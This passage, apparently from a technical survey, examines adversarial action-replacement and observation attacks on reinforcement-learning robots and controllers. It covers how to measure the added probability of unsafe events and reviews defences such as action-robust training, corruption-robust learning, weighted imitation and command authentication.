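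On average, the experimenter would see about 8 events without the attack and 23 with it. The 95% interval for the uplift would run from about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, so 770 episodes in each arm are enough to show that the attack has an effect but too few to estimate its size precisely. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus half a percentage point would take about 6,000 episodes in each arm. At the edge of the stairs, where one swap raises the chance of a fall from 16% to 91.6%, ten episodes in each arm would be enough to detect the effect.

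Fifty episodes are too few to measure small probabilities. If an attack raises the event probability to 3%, there is a 22% chance that the event never happens in 50 attacked episodes. Seeing no events in 50 episodes is compatible with a probability of up to about 6%.

Using the same random numbers in the attacked and unattacked arms can reduce the number of episodes needed. Each attacked episode is then paired with an unattacked one that is identical up to the first replaced action. If the attack never prevents an event that would otherwise have happened, about 390 pairs are enough to distinguish an event probability of 1% from one of 3%.

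### Uplift at each budget

Each uplift is measured at one budget, so the experimenter should plot it against the number of replacements allowed. Starting with an unlimited budget helps. The method in *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* first computes the highest event probability that unlimited disturbances can cause. If this is below the level that would violate the safety requirement, no number of disturbances can break the strategy, and the search for a breaking point is unnecessary.

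The plot should also show how many replacements the attacker actually made. In *Less is More* (2024), which attacks driving policies, attackers trained with a higher cap on attacked steps did not reliably attack more often. In most cases, they caused collisions in more than 70% of episodes within three or four attacked steps. But their perturbations didn't always work, so three attacked steps may have changed fewer than three actions. The 70% is the collision rate under attack, so the increase due to the attack is smaller if the car sometimes crashes without one.

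Each point on the curve needs a comparison with an attacker that makes the same number of replacements and chooses the new actions by the same rule, but acts at random times. Without this comparison, the experimenter can't tell whether the attacker's timing mattered or whether replacements at any time would have raised the probability as much. A second comparison, with both timing and actions random, would show how much the choice of action contributes.

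### When the event is too rare to count

Detecting that an attack has tripled an event's small probability p takes about 7.8/p episodes with the attack and the same number without it. That is 78,000 episodes of each kind for an event that normally happens once in 10,000 episodes, and 7.8 million for one that happens once in a million.

The experimenter doesn't always need a precise baseline. If the robot is one row in from the edge with two moves left, two replacements raise its chance of falling from about 0.1% to 81%. The uplift would still be about 81 points if the baseline were 0.01%. If the event is rare both with and without the attack, the ratio of the two probabilities is also worth reporting. An attack that raises a probability from one in a million to one in 10,000 has an uplift of only 0.01 percentage points, but makes the event a hundred times as likely.

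For a system with a small known model, the exact recursion gives both probabilities with no sampling error. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* uses a similar approach for trained neural networks, although its attacker changes observations rather than actions. The software starts from the first state, gets the network's action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this until there are no new states. A model checker then computes the event probability from the resulting Markov chain. The software also builds a second chain in which the attacker alters the network's observation in every state.

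An attack's score is the absolute difference between the two probabilities, so an attack that prevents collisions can score as highly as one that causes them. The paper compares three attackers. Two can change only one feature of the observation, such as the fuel reading, and the third uses a standard method to change the whole observation.

| Event | Best attack on one feature | Standard method on one feature | Standard method on all features |
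|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives around forever with a passenger | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel (fuel reading attacked) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Blackout within 100 steps | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

Disrupting everything failed in both taxi cases. The paper suggests that narrower attacks do better when the event requires the agent to keep making some correct decisions. For example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger before it can drive around with one forever.

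The printed baselines for the last two events, 0.1 and 0.2, are probably misprints. Adding 0.98 to a baseline of 0.2 would give a blackout probability of 1.18. Baselines of 0.01 and 0.02 would fit all the figures.

To find the best attack on one feature, the software lists every action that an allowed change could make the network choose in each state, and the model checker picks the most harmful. For an attacker who replaces actions directly, the list is every available action. The published method lets the attacker interfere in every state, so plotting uplift against the number of replacements would require adding the remaining budget to the state. The method also needs more memory than building a chain for a single attack, which limits the size of the system it can handle.

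If the system is too large for exact calculation, *rare-event simulation* can reduce the number of episodes needed. One version is importance sampling, the weighting technique that LCB-H uses. Without an attack, the robot one row in from the edge falls only if it slips south twice, which has a probability of 1/30 × 1/30, or 1/900. If the experimenter changes the simulator so that the robot goes south half the time, a quarter of the simulated episodes end in a fall. Each of these counts as only 1/225 of a fall, because the change made both slips 15 times as likely. The average is 1/4 × 1/225, which equals the original 1/900. Getting a standard error of 10% of the true value takes about 300 episodes this way, compared with 90,000 in the original simulator.

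Another version, *splitting*, divides the path to the event into stages. The experimenter estimates the chance that the robot reaches the edge, then restarts many copies from there and measures the fraction that fall. Multiplying the two gives the overall probability. Each stage happens about once in 30 attempts, which is much easier to measure than once in 900. In the attacked arm, each copy must also restart with the number of replacements the attacker had left when the robot reached the edge.

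Both versions can mislead an experimenter who overlooks one of the ways the event can happen. If there were a second staircase to the north, a simulator that pushes the robot south would almost never send it there. The estimate would probably be too low, but its interval could still be narrow.

### Reward can rise as safety gets worse

Published attacks often report lost reward instead of event probability. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports both reward and safety violations, and its results show that the two can give very different estimates of harm. The attacked controllers were trained to earn reward within a limit on safety cost. All the attacks changed the controller's observations slightly at every step, and none replaced its actions. The results are therefore useful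 for comparing ways of measuring harm, but not for estimating the effect of replacing a few actions.

In DroneRun, a simulated drone has to stay inside a corridor and below a speed limit. Safety cost is the number of steps in an episode, out of at most 300, on which the drone breaks either rule. Each attacked row in the table covers 50 episodes. The last column is calculated from the total number of unsafe steps and the 300-step limit.

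| Size of the change to observations | Mean return | Mean safety cost | Episodes with any violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1,137 | 0.00 | None |
| 0.05 | 829.0 | 8.68 | Between 2 and 50 of 50 |
| 0.20 | 963.9 | 256.14 | Between 43 and 50 of 50 |

*Return* is the total reward in an episode. Both attacks reduced it, but the larger perturbation reduced it less and caused almost 30 times as many unsafe steps. Ranking the two attacks by lost reward would therefore put them in the wrong order. Breaking the speed limit may help the drone earn reward, which would explain the mismatch.

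Safety cost is a better measure than reward, but it still doesn't determine the event probability. With the smaller perturbation, the 434 unsafe steps could have come from just two episodes with many unsafe steps each, or from brief violations in all 50 episodes.

DroneRun also shows why it matters to compare an attack with random noise. At a perturbation size of 0.10, the attack produced a mean cost of 65.6, against a baseline of zero, but random noise of the same size produced a mean cost of 128.8 in a separate test of 20 episodes. The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of environment and perturbation size.

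In the MetaDrive driving simulator, the strongest attack raised the mean safety cost from 0.01 to 11.93, while return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. The safety cost counted only steps above 10 km/h. A collision, the most obvious bad event, ended the episode without adding to the cost.

An attack can also look less harmful if it ends episodes early. In DroneCircle, where a drone flies in a circle between safety boundaries, the mean total cost fell from 54.8 to 43.2 when the perturbation size rose from 0.05 to 0.10, because larger perturbations ended episodes sooner and left less time for violations. From the smallest perturbation (0.01) to the largest (0.20), the violation rate per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. Fan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting total cost together with the violation rate and how often episodes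 end early.

They also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, and here they did count a bad event, the robot leaving the track. This happened in 17 of 19 attacked runs, none of 20 runs without an attack, and none of 5 runs with random noise. The estimated uplift from the attack is 89 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 63 to 97 if the runs were independent. They pooled runs from four sessions and didn't alternate between attacked and unattacked runs, so changes in conditions during a session could have affected the result. The five random-noise runs are weak evidence by themselves because they are compatible with a probability of leaving the track of up to 45%.

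### Attacks that target a chosen behaviour

An attacker can also aim for a particular behaviour directly. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate policy to show the behaviour the attacker wants and, at the same time, trains an attacker to make the victim imitate it. The motivating example is a robot that collects coins. An attacker that minimises the robot's reward keeps it away from the coins but doesn't make it hit a bomb.

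The separate policy learns from pairs of short recordings, with a label marking which recording in each pair is closer to the desired behaviour. In the experiments, a program supplied between 1,000 and 9,000 error-free labels for each task, so the results don't show how well the method works with human judgments. The attacker makes small changes to the victim's observations rather than replacing its actions.

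The victims were simulated robot arms. In half of the 16 tests, the attacker tried to make the arm move an object to within 5 cm of the wrong location. In the others, it tried to make the arm do the opposite of its job, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The attacks succeeded between 72.5% and 99% of the time, while random perturbations succeeded at most 5.5% of the time, which suggests that the attacks raised the probability of each event by nearly the full success rate. The events were defined in advance, but they are harmless in themselves.

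Bai and colleagues compared RAT with two earlier attacks designed to reduce reward. They retrained both to produce a chosen behaviour, using rewards learned from the same labels. RAT's higher success rates therefore show that it is better at producing that behaviour, but they don't measure how much an attacker loses by trying to reduce reward instead.

### Counting compromised agents

When the target is a team of agents, the experimenter has to choose whether to measure the attack budget by the number of agents attacked or by the strength of the interference with each one. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies both. The attacker changes the observations of a randomly chosen subset of agents. It first works out which joint action by those agents would do the most harm, assuming that the others do their best to compensate. It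 then looks for small changes to the observations that make the compromised agents choose those actions. An attacker who could replace actions would need only the first step.

They prove that attacking m agents for one step can raise the expected safety cost by at most

$$2m^2\epsilon L c\left(p+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where ε is the size of the perturbation, L is how sharply the policies react to changes in their observations, c limits one agent's influence on the cost, p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state next, and γ is the discount factor. One factor of m is there because compromising more agents makes a change in the team's joint action more likely, and the other because the change can do more harm. Doubling the number of agents therefore quadruples the limit, while doubling the perturbation only doubles it.

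An upper limit doesn't establish how the actual harm grows. In one simulated task, six agents control two robotic hands, and the cost counts steps on which a finger bends too far. With a fixed perturbation size, the version of the attack that targets cost gave these mean costs:

| Victims' training method | No attack | One agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
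| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

The increase in cost over the unattacked level was 1.6 to 3.2 times as large with three compromised agents as with one. An increase proportional to the square of the number of compromised agents would have been nine times as large.

In HalfCheetah, where six agents control a running robot, compromising more agents generally raised the cost more than small increases in perturbation size did. This result, found for two training methods, is the direct evidence that the number of agents matters more than perturbation size. The comparison depends on the range of each, since there is no natural way to equate an extra agent with an amount of perturbation. The practical lesson for action replacement is to count every overridden agent, not just every attacked step.

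Zhu and colleagues report safety cost rather than event probability. The attack again caused no drop in reward that would have revealed it. In the robotic-hand task, the MAPPO-Lag team earned a reward of 626.6 with three compromised agents and 618.7 without an attack.

### What studies of attacks on actions have measured

Studies that interfere with actions or with their effects have used several different measures.

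| Study | Interference | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Haroon and colleagues | Blocked commands, so that the last one repeats | Share of episodes ending in a crash |
| Oakley and colleagues | Changed transition probabilities | Probability of reaching the goal safely and in time |
| *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* | Disturbances that override actions | Disturbances needed to violate a required probability, in theory only |
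| Fu and colleagues | Replaced or added tool calls | Share of attacks the agents resisted |
| Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues | Changes added to each action | Visits to the attacker's goal per episode |
| Lee, Ghadai and colleagues | Changes added to actions, within a total size | Reward |
| McMahan and colleagues | Replaced actions in unmonitored areas | Reward |
| Liu and Lai | Replaced actions during training | Number of replacements, and disagreement with the target policy |

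Haroon and colleagues come closest to measuring how much replacing actions raises the event probability, because they count crashes and compare their attacker with simpler timing rules. But their attacker can't choose the new action and has no fixed budget. The critical point attack from 2020 also made cars crash with very few interventions, but it altered observations instead of actions. None of the experiments in the table measures the increase from a fixed number of freely chosen replacements and compares it with the increase from randomly timed replacements.

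## Defences and what they guarantee

A robot's owner can plan routes on which a replaced action does little harm, use a learning method that tolerates some false experience, or stop altered commands before they reach the wheels. Most published guarantees put a limit on how much reward the robot can lose, but few cover an attacker who chooses when to use a fixed number of replacements.

### Planning for an attacker who takes control at random

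Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, defined the *probabilistic action-robust Markov decision process*. At each step, the agent's action goes through with probability 1 − α, and an adversary picks the action with probability α. The agent wants the policy that earns the most against the worst adversary:

$$\pi^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar{\pi}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim(1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)+\alpha\,\bar{\pi}(\cdot\mid s_t)$$

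Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the adversary's policy and γ is the discount factor. The owner only has to choose one number, α, rather than list every way the real environment might differ from the model. Tessler and colleagues prove that some optimal policy is deterministic. Their algorithm finds such a policy by alternately computing the agent's best policy against the current adversary and improving the adversary.

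For simulated robots, Tessler and colleagues trained one neural network as the agent and another as the adversary. They tuned the method on the one-legged hopper, settled on an α of 0.1, and reused the settings on other robots. The resulting agents usually did better than ordinary ones when random actions sometimes replaced their own or when the robot's mass changed, and often even without any disturbance. However, they did worse at balancing a pendulum. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn this task, or that the settings tuned on the hopper didn't suit it.

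Those tests show that the agents tolerate random faults, but they don't measure protection against an attacker who picks the worst action at the worst moment.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, studied the same kind of adversary in episodes of H steps. The best achievable values satisfy

$$V_h^{*}(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q_h^{*}(s,a)+\alpha\min_{b}Q_h^{*}(s,b)$$

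The agent should therefore take the action with the highest Q, whatever α is. The protection comes from Q, which includes the harm an adversary could do on later steps. A robot that follows this rule may avoid the edge of the stairs, but once there, it has no special action that makes a swap less dangerous.

Their algorithm, *ARRLC*, learns such a policy without knowing the transition probabilities. It trains in an undisturbed simulator, where it plays the adversary itself with probability α. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the reward, and the gap between them limits how far the current policy can be from the best one. It needs on the order of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes to get within ε of the best value, ignoring logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. No algorithm can improve on this in general. For a 20-by-20 landing with four actions, 100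 moves and an ε of 0.01, the formula gives 16 trillion episodes. An owner who knows the transition probabilities can solve the equation directly.

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, deal with action perturbation. Their adversary can change every action by up to ε. The method accounts for the most harmful change without training a separate adversary:

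$$Q_{\text{adv}}(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\epsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(s',a'+\delta)\right]$$

where δ is the change to the next action, a′. The agent also keeps an ordinary Q, and a weight sets the balance between normal performance and robustness. If the two would push the policy in opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part of each update.

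A defence is not useful if ε is high enough to allow any replacement, because the adversary then controls every action and every policy has the same value. Limiting the number of replacements avoids this problem.

### From random control to a fixed budget

A policy that withstands an adversary with a 5% chance of control may still fail against an attacker who can replace one action. The table illustrates this with the three-step walker from the earlier example. It gives the walker's chance of falling on the original path, where each step may be narrow or wide, and on a detour that is always wide.

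| Attacker | Original path | Always wide |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of control at each step | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| One-in-three chance of control at each step | 27.9% | 9.7% |
| One replacement | 56.0% | 10.0% |
| Three replacements | 67.1% | 27.1% |

With a one-in-three chance of control at each step, the attacker makes one replacement per walk on average. On the original path it causes only half as many falls as an attacker who always has one replacement, because it can't choose to act at a narrow step. On the wide path timing gives no advantage, so the two attackers do about equally well.

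Suppose arriving is worth 1, a fall is worth 0 and taking the detour subtracts 0.1. With α at 0.05, the original path is worth 0.954 and the detour 0.885, so the optimal policy takes the original path. An attacker with one replacement then makes the walker fall 56% of the time. With α at one third, the detour is worth 0.803 and the original path 0.721, so the optimal policy takes the detour. A larger α can therefore help against a fixed budget, but there is no general formula for matching α to a budget.

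A guarantee against random control does imply a weak one against a fixed budget. Let $p_\alpha$ be the highest event probability that an adversary with chance α can achieve against a deterministic policy. That adversary could imitate any attack with B replacements. At the steps where the attack replaces an action, it would try to do the same, and at every other step it would repeat the agent's own choice. All the replacements go through with probability at least $\alpha^B$, so the highest event probability with B replacements, W(B), satisfies

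$$W(B)\leq\frac{p_\alpha}{\alpha^{B}}$$

With an α of 0.05, the limit is 20 times $p_\alpha$ for one replacement and 3.2 million times $p_\alpha$ for five. For five replacements, $p_\alpha$ would therefore have to be below about three in ten million for the limit to be of any use to the owner. With an α of 0.5, the limit for five replacements is only 32 times $p_\alpha$.

To use this inequality, the owner also needs a guarantee about the event rather than ordinary reward. The owner can get one by training the agent without discounting, using a reward of 1 for finishing an episode without the event and 0 otherwise.

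### Planning for a fixed number of replacements

The owner can also put the attacker's remaining budget directly into the agent's plan. Let $U_h(s,b)$ be the lowest event probability the agent can ensure from state s at step h when the attacker has b replacements left. The attacker's two options are the same as before. Leaving action a alone leads to an event probability of $L_h(s,a,b)$, and making the best replacement leads to $R_h(s,b)$, with both now calculated from U. The agent picks the action that limits the damage:

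$$U_h(s,b)=\min_a\max\{L_h(s,a,b),\,R_h(s,b)\}=\max\left\{\min_a L_h(s,a,b),\;R_h(s,b)\right\}$$

The two forms are equal because R doesn't depend on the agent's choice. As with random control, the agent can't protect the current step, so it has to avoid dangerous states in advance. Filling in this table takes about as long as filling in the attacker's, so it is easy for a small known environment. But the resulting policy can depend on b, which the agent may not know.

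McMahan and colleagues treat defence as a *Stackelberg game*, in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then responds with the best attack on it. They argue that planning against one known attack is unsafe, because other attackers may use different methods and an attacker could lie about its method to lure the agent into a bad policy.

If the agent sees the true state and the attacker can't alter observations, working backwards through the episode gives an optimal defence in polynomial time. The agent doesn't need to randomise, because the attacker sees each chosen action before responding. If the attacker can alter observations, even finding a nearly optimal defence is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case.

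In the grid experiment, the defended policy goes between the two unmonitored areas and still earns 3 under the strongest attack, compared with −160 for the original policy. The defence did not reduce the reward, but only because this grid has an equally good route that the attacker can't reach.

The experiment limited where the attacker could act but not how often. Adding a budget counter to the state makes it possible to compute a budgeted attack, but this doesn't work for defence, because the efficient method assumes that the agent sees the whole state and the counter is hidden from the agent.

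*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* also covers how to find a policy with the highest breaking point. The method uses the same layers as before, one for each number of disturbances left, but the agent's actions are now choices in a game. For the worst-case breaking point, each layer requires a *quadratic program*, in which variables can be multiplied together, instead of a linear one. The general problem is in PSPACE, as is testing a given policy. For the expected breaking point, current algorithms find only approximate answers. The paper suggests that modern solvers would handle the worst-case computation well but reports no experiments.

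A small example in the paper shows why it matters how many disturbances the attacker has left. The agent has to reach its goal with probability at least 0.75. In one state, it takes one action if the attacker still has a disturbance left and a different action if not. This policy has a breaking point of 2, which no policy that ignores the number of remaining disturbances can match. A robot that has just slid south after choosing east can't follow such a policy reliably, because it can't tell whether it slipped or the attacker replaced its action.

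### What the detour costs

On the original path, one replacement was enough to violate the requirement that the walker stay upright with probability above 0.5. On the wide path, the walker stays upright with probability 0.729 even after three replacements. The walk has only three steps, so no attack on it can violate the requirement.

The value of the detour depends on how often attacks happen. Without an attack, the walker never falls on either path. If an attacker with one replacement targets a share q of walks, the detour prevents (0.56 − 0.10)q = 0.46q falls per walk on average. With q at 1%, and with arrival worth 1 and a fall worth 0, the owner should accept a reward penalty of at most 0.0046 for taking the detour. If a fall is worth −50 instead, this limit rises to about 0.23.

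Worst-case planning in effect sets q, the probability of an attack, to 1. It suits an owner who can't tolerate the bad event or has no idea how likely an attack is, but it can lead to expensive precautions against an attack that almost never happens.

### Learning despite corrupted episodes

An agent in training also has to keep false experience from changing its policy. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner whose adversary corrupts C of its K episodes by choosing their rewards and transition probabilities. The other episodes follow the true environment, and the learner doesn't know C.

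Action replacement fits this description because, when the agent chooses east and the attacker substitutes south, "east" has the reward and transition probabilities of south for that step. Every disrupted episode contains at least one replacement, so replacing C actions disrupts at most C episodes, and fewer if several replacements fall in the same episode.

Attacks on the first few episodes can do lasting harm because standard learners rely on those episodes for exploration. A learner can allow for false results if it knows a limit on their number. If at most c of the n results for an action are false, and each result is between 0 and 1, their average is off by at most c/n, so the learner can widen its margin of error by that much. For example, three false results in 100 can shift the average by at most 0.03.

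Lykouris and colleagues don't assume that the learner knows such a limit. They run several learners in parallel, each built to tolerate a different amount of corruption. The less tolerant ones find good actions quickly, and the more tolerant ones correct them if corrupted episodes have misled them. In the worst case, the regret over T steps is of the order of

$$(C+1)\left(\sqrt{SAT}+AS(C+S)\right)$$

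ignoring logarithms and powers of H. For the ten-position ring from Liu and Lai's attack experiments, with five actions and a billion ten-step episodes, this is about 710,000 without corruption and 760 million with 1,000 corrupted episodes.

Later algorithms avoid this multiplication. One from 2022, cited in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026), has regret of order $\sqrt{K}+C$, where $C$ measures the total change to rewards and transition probabilities. This matches a lower bound proved in 2021. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also studies corruption of both rewards and transitions, but its exploration procedure is computationally inefficient.

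*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) gives a bound whose main terms are $U+\sqrt{UC}$, where U grows with the square of the logarithm of T. Bounds of this type often assume that only the rewards are corrupted. A bound with that assumption doesn't cover a replaced action, which can also change the next state.

### Why the number of replacements can understate the corruption

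The $\sqrt{K}+C$ bound can use a different measure of corruption from the one used for the attacks described earlier. This explains why the bound seems to conflict with those attacks, in which efficient learners learned the attacker's policy after relatively few replacements.

In every episode, the α-portion attacker would punish the robot for choosing any direction but west. This alters the transition probabilities for east, north and south in every episode, even those in which the robot chooses west and the attacker does nothing. The C in the $\sqrt{K}+C$ bound measures these changes, so it grows in proportion to K, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret shrinks.

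The number of disrupted episodes is a safe value for C if the attacker decides which episodes to disrupt before seeing the agent's choices in them. An attacker who waits for a particular action can do more damage with each replacement, because a learner has little evidence about actions it rarely takes. If the attacker disrupts most of the robot's few attempts to go east, the robot has almost no reliable evidence about going east, even though nearly all its episodes are undisrupted.

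Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, allow an attacker to wait in this way. Their attacker changes the observed reward after seeing the action, and the learner knows a limit C on the total change. In their setting, each decision stands alone, with no states to move between. Over T decisions, the regret is of the order of

$$\sqrt{dT\log A}+dC$$

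ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features that describe an action. Four unrelated actions need four features. The dC term is unavoidable, up to logarithms. A learner can therefore limit the damage from an attacker who sees its choices, if it knows the attacker's budget. But the result doesn't extend to a robot whose actions also determine where it goes next.

Schlisselberg and colleagues consider interference at the same steps of every episode. A regret bound that adds C is useless here, because even one fully corrupted step per episode makes C proportional to K. They instead let the transition probabilities change arbitrarily at Λ fixed steps and assume that the probabilities at all other steps stay the same. If the vulnerable steps are consecutive and the learner knows which they are, the regret is of order $H\sqrt{K(SA)^{\Lambda+1}}$.

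With the ring's numbers, the regret bound is about 16 million for one vulnerable step, compared with a maximum possible regret of 10 billion. For five vulnerable steps it is about 40 billion, which exceeds that maximum, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the learner doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, regret grows with $K^{2/3}$ instead of the square root of K. The approach also works better for a machine that reaches its weak point at the same step each time than for a robot that may reach the stairs early or late.

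### Low regret and frequent accidents

A learner with zero regret can still have many accidents. For example, a robot that always goes east at the stairs has zero regret but falls about 1,600 times in 10,000 episodes. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) points out that earlier work on corruption relates regret to the amount of corruption but doesn't address whether the learner satisfies its safety constraints.

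Regret does limit the number of events if the reward is 1 for an episode without the event and 0 otherwise. Let $p^{*}$ be the lowest event probability any policy can achieve without an attack. If the regret bound compares policies in the clean environment, the owner only has to add the events that the replacements cause directly. There can be no more of these than disrupted episodes, so with at most C disrupted episodes,

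$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of events}]\leq Kp^{*}+\mathrm{Regret}(K)+C$$

If the long way has the lowest probability of a fall, 1%, the first term is 100 falls in 10,000 episodes. Fifty disrupted episodes can add 50 falls directly, and the regret term covers the falls caused by choosing worse policies while learning. Robust learning can reduce the regret term, but it can't stop a replaced action from sending the robot down the stairs.

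### Filtering poisoned demonstrations

An agent that learns from stored data offers the owner another opportunity, because the owner can check the data before training. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use a small set of trusted demonstrations to judge a larger set that may be corrupt. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If it gives a recorded episode τ a probability d(τ) of coming from the trusted set, the weight of that episode in training is

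$$w(\tau)=\frac{d(\tau)}{1-d(\tau)}$$

with a minimum of 0.001 and a maximum of 2. An episode with a d of 0.6 has a weight of 1.5, and one with a d of 0.1 has a weight of about 0.11. The agent then imitates the weighted recordings. The owner doesn't need to know how the attacker changed them.

Pandian and Baheri prove an upper bound on the imitation error that doesn't depend on the share of corrupted episodes, provided the maximum weight is at least 1/(1 − share) and the minimum weight is low enough. A maximum weight of 2 covers data in which up to half the episodes are corrupted. The bound also includes a term for the classifier's mistakes.

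In tests on simulated robots, "action poisoning" meant adding strong random noise to recorded actions. In HalfCheetah, the weighted method still scored above 10,000 when every episode in the larger set was corrupt, while ordinary imitation dropped to about 2,500. The theorem can't explain this result because it requires some clean data. Weighting doesn't obviously explain it either, because the larger set had no clean episodes to favour and the method doesn't train the policy on the trusted set.

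Strong noise throughout an episode is also easier to detect than a few carefully chosen changes. On several tasks, Q-Incept planted backdoors by altering at most 0.3% of training steps. An episode with one altered action may look almost normal to a classifier that judges whole episodes. In the attack by Kalra and colleagues, all the recorded actions were genuine. Pandian and Baheri's experiments are therefore good evidence of protection against crude corruption, but weak evidence of protection against a targeted attack with a small budget.

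### Checking commands on the way to the motors

McMahan and colleagues warn that even an optimal defence may not help if the attacker is too powerful, and they call for better detection to restrict what the attacker can do. For action replacement, detection means checking commands between the policy and the motors. The attacks each check can stop depend on where the attacker gains access.

*Authentication* protects a command in transit. The robot's main computer attaches a code calculated from the command, its step number and a secret key. The motor controller has the same key, recalculates the code and rejects the command if the codes don't match. Without the key, an attacker on the link between them can't produce a valid code for a replacement command. Including the step number prevents the attacker from reusing an old command.

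The attacker can still block commands, and in Haroon and colleagues' simulations this was enough to crash every machine. The controller therefore needs a safe response to a missing command. A robot vacuum can stop, but a drone in flight can't safely switch off its motors.

Authentication also fails if the attacker changes the command before the computer attaches the authentication code. In Salehi and Pattabiraman's work on drones, for example, the attacker overwrites the command in memory. The attacker's command then gets a valid code and passes the check. An attacker inside the motor controller can instead change the command after the check.

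*Comparing chosen and executed actions* requires the motor controller to report what it carried out, so that the agent can check this against its own record. If the robot chose east and the controller reports south, the robot can tell that it didn't just slip. The report comes too late to prevent a fall on that step, but the agent can use it to stop further attacks and to give a resilient policy the number of replacements the attacker has used.

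Reporting the executed action back to the robot also protects learning. If the robot chose east but the attacker substituted south, the robot can record the result under south, and the exchange and α-portion attacks then no longer mislead it. The report needs protection too, because an attacker who controls traffic in both directions, as a malicious router does, could change south back to east.

A *safety filter* replaces commands that it classifies as dangerous with safer ones. It can block the attacker's command only if it comes after the point of tampering. If it comes earlier, it approves east and the attacker then sends south instead. The filter also needs a trustworthy reading of the robot's position, since an attacker who falsifies the reading to show the robot in the middle of the landing can get south approved.

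Even a well-placed filter blocks only the actions it classifies as dangerous. Suppose it blocks south at the edge of the stairs but allows west, because going west doesn't usually cause a fall on the next move. The attacker can then send the robot west along the narrow strip. If the robot continues that way, it falls in 45% of episodes. The filter has reduced the uplift from 75.6 to 29 percentage points. To reduce it further, the filter would have to account for the chance of a fall over the rest of the episode.

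| Check | Attacker on the link | Attacker who alters the command before the code is attached | Attacker inside the motor controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Prevents replacement but not blocking | No protection | No protection |
| Comparison with an authenticated report | Detects the replacement afterwards | Detects it if the agent's own record is intact | No protection if the attacker can forge the report |
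| Filter before the tampering | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Filter after the tampering | Blocks commands it recognises as dangerous | Blocks commands it recognises as dangerous | Works only if the filter sits between the controller and the motors |

A filter can also mislead an agent that is still learning. If the filter replaces south with north without reporting the change, the agent records the result of north under "south", just as it would after an attack. The filter therefore has to report its replacements to the agent.

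The owner can also use these checks to justify planning for a particular budget. If a reliable report lets the robot stop safely after the first mismatch, the attacker gets only one replacement. One replacement can still cause a fall, as at the edge of the stairs, so the robot also needs a filter or a different route.
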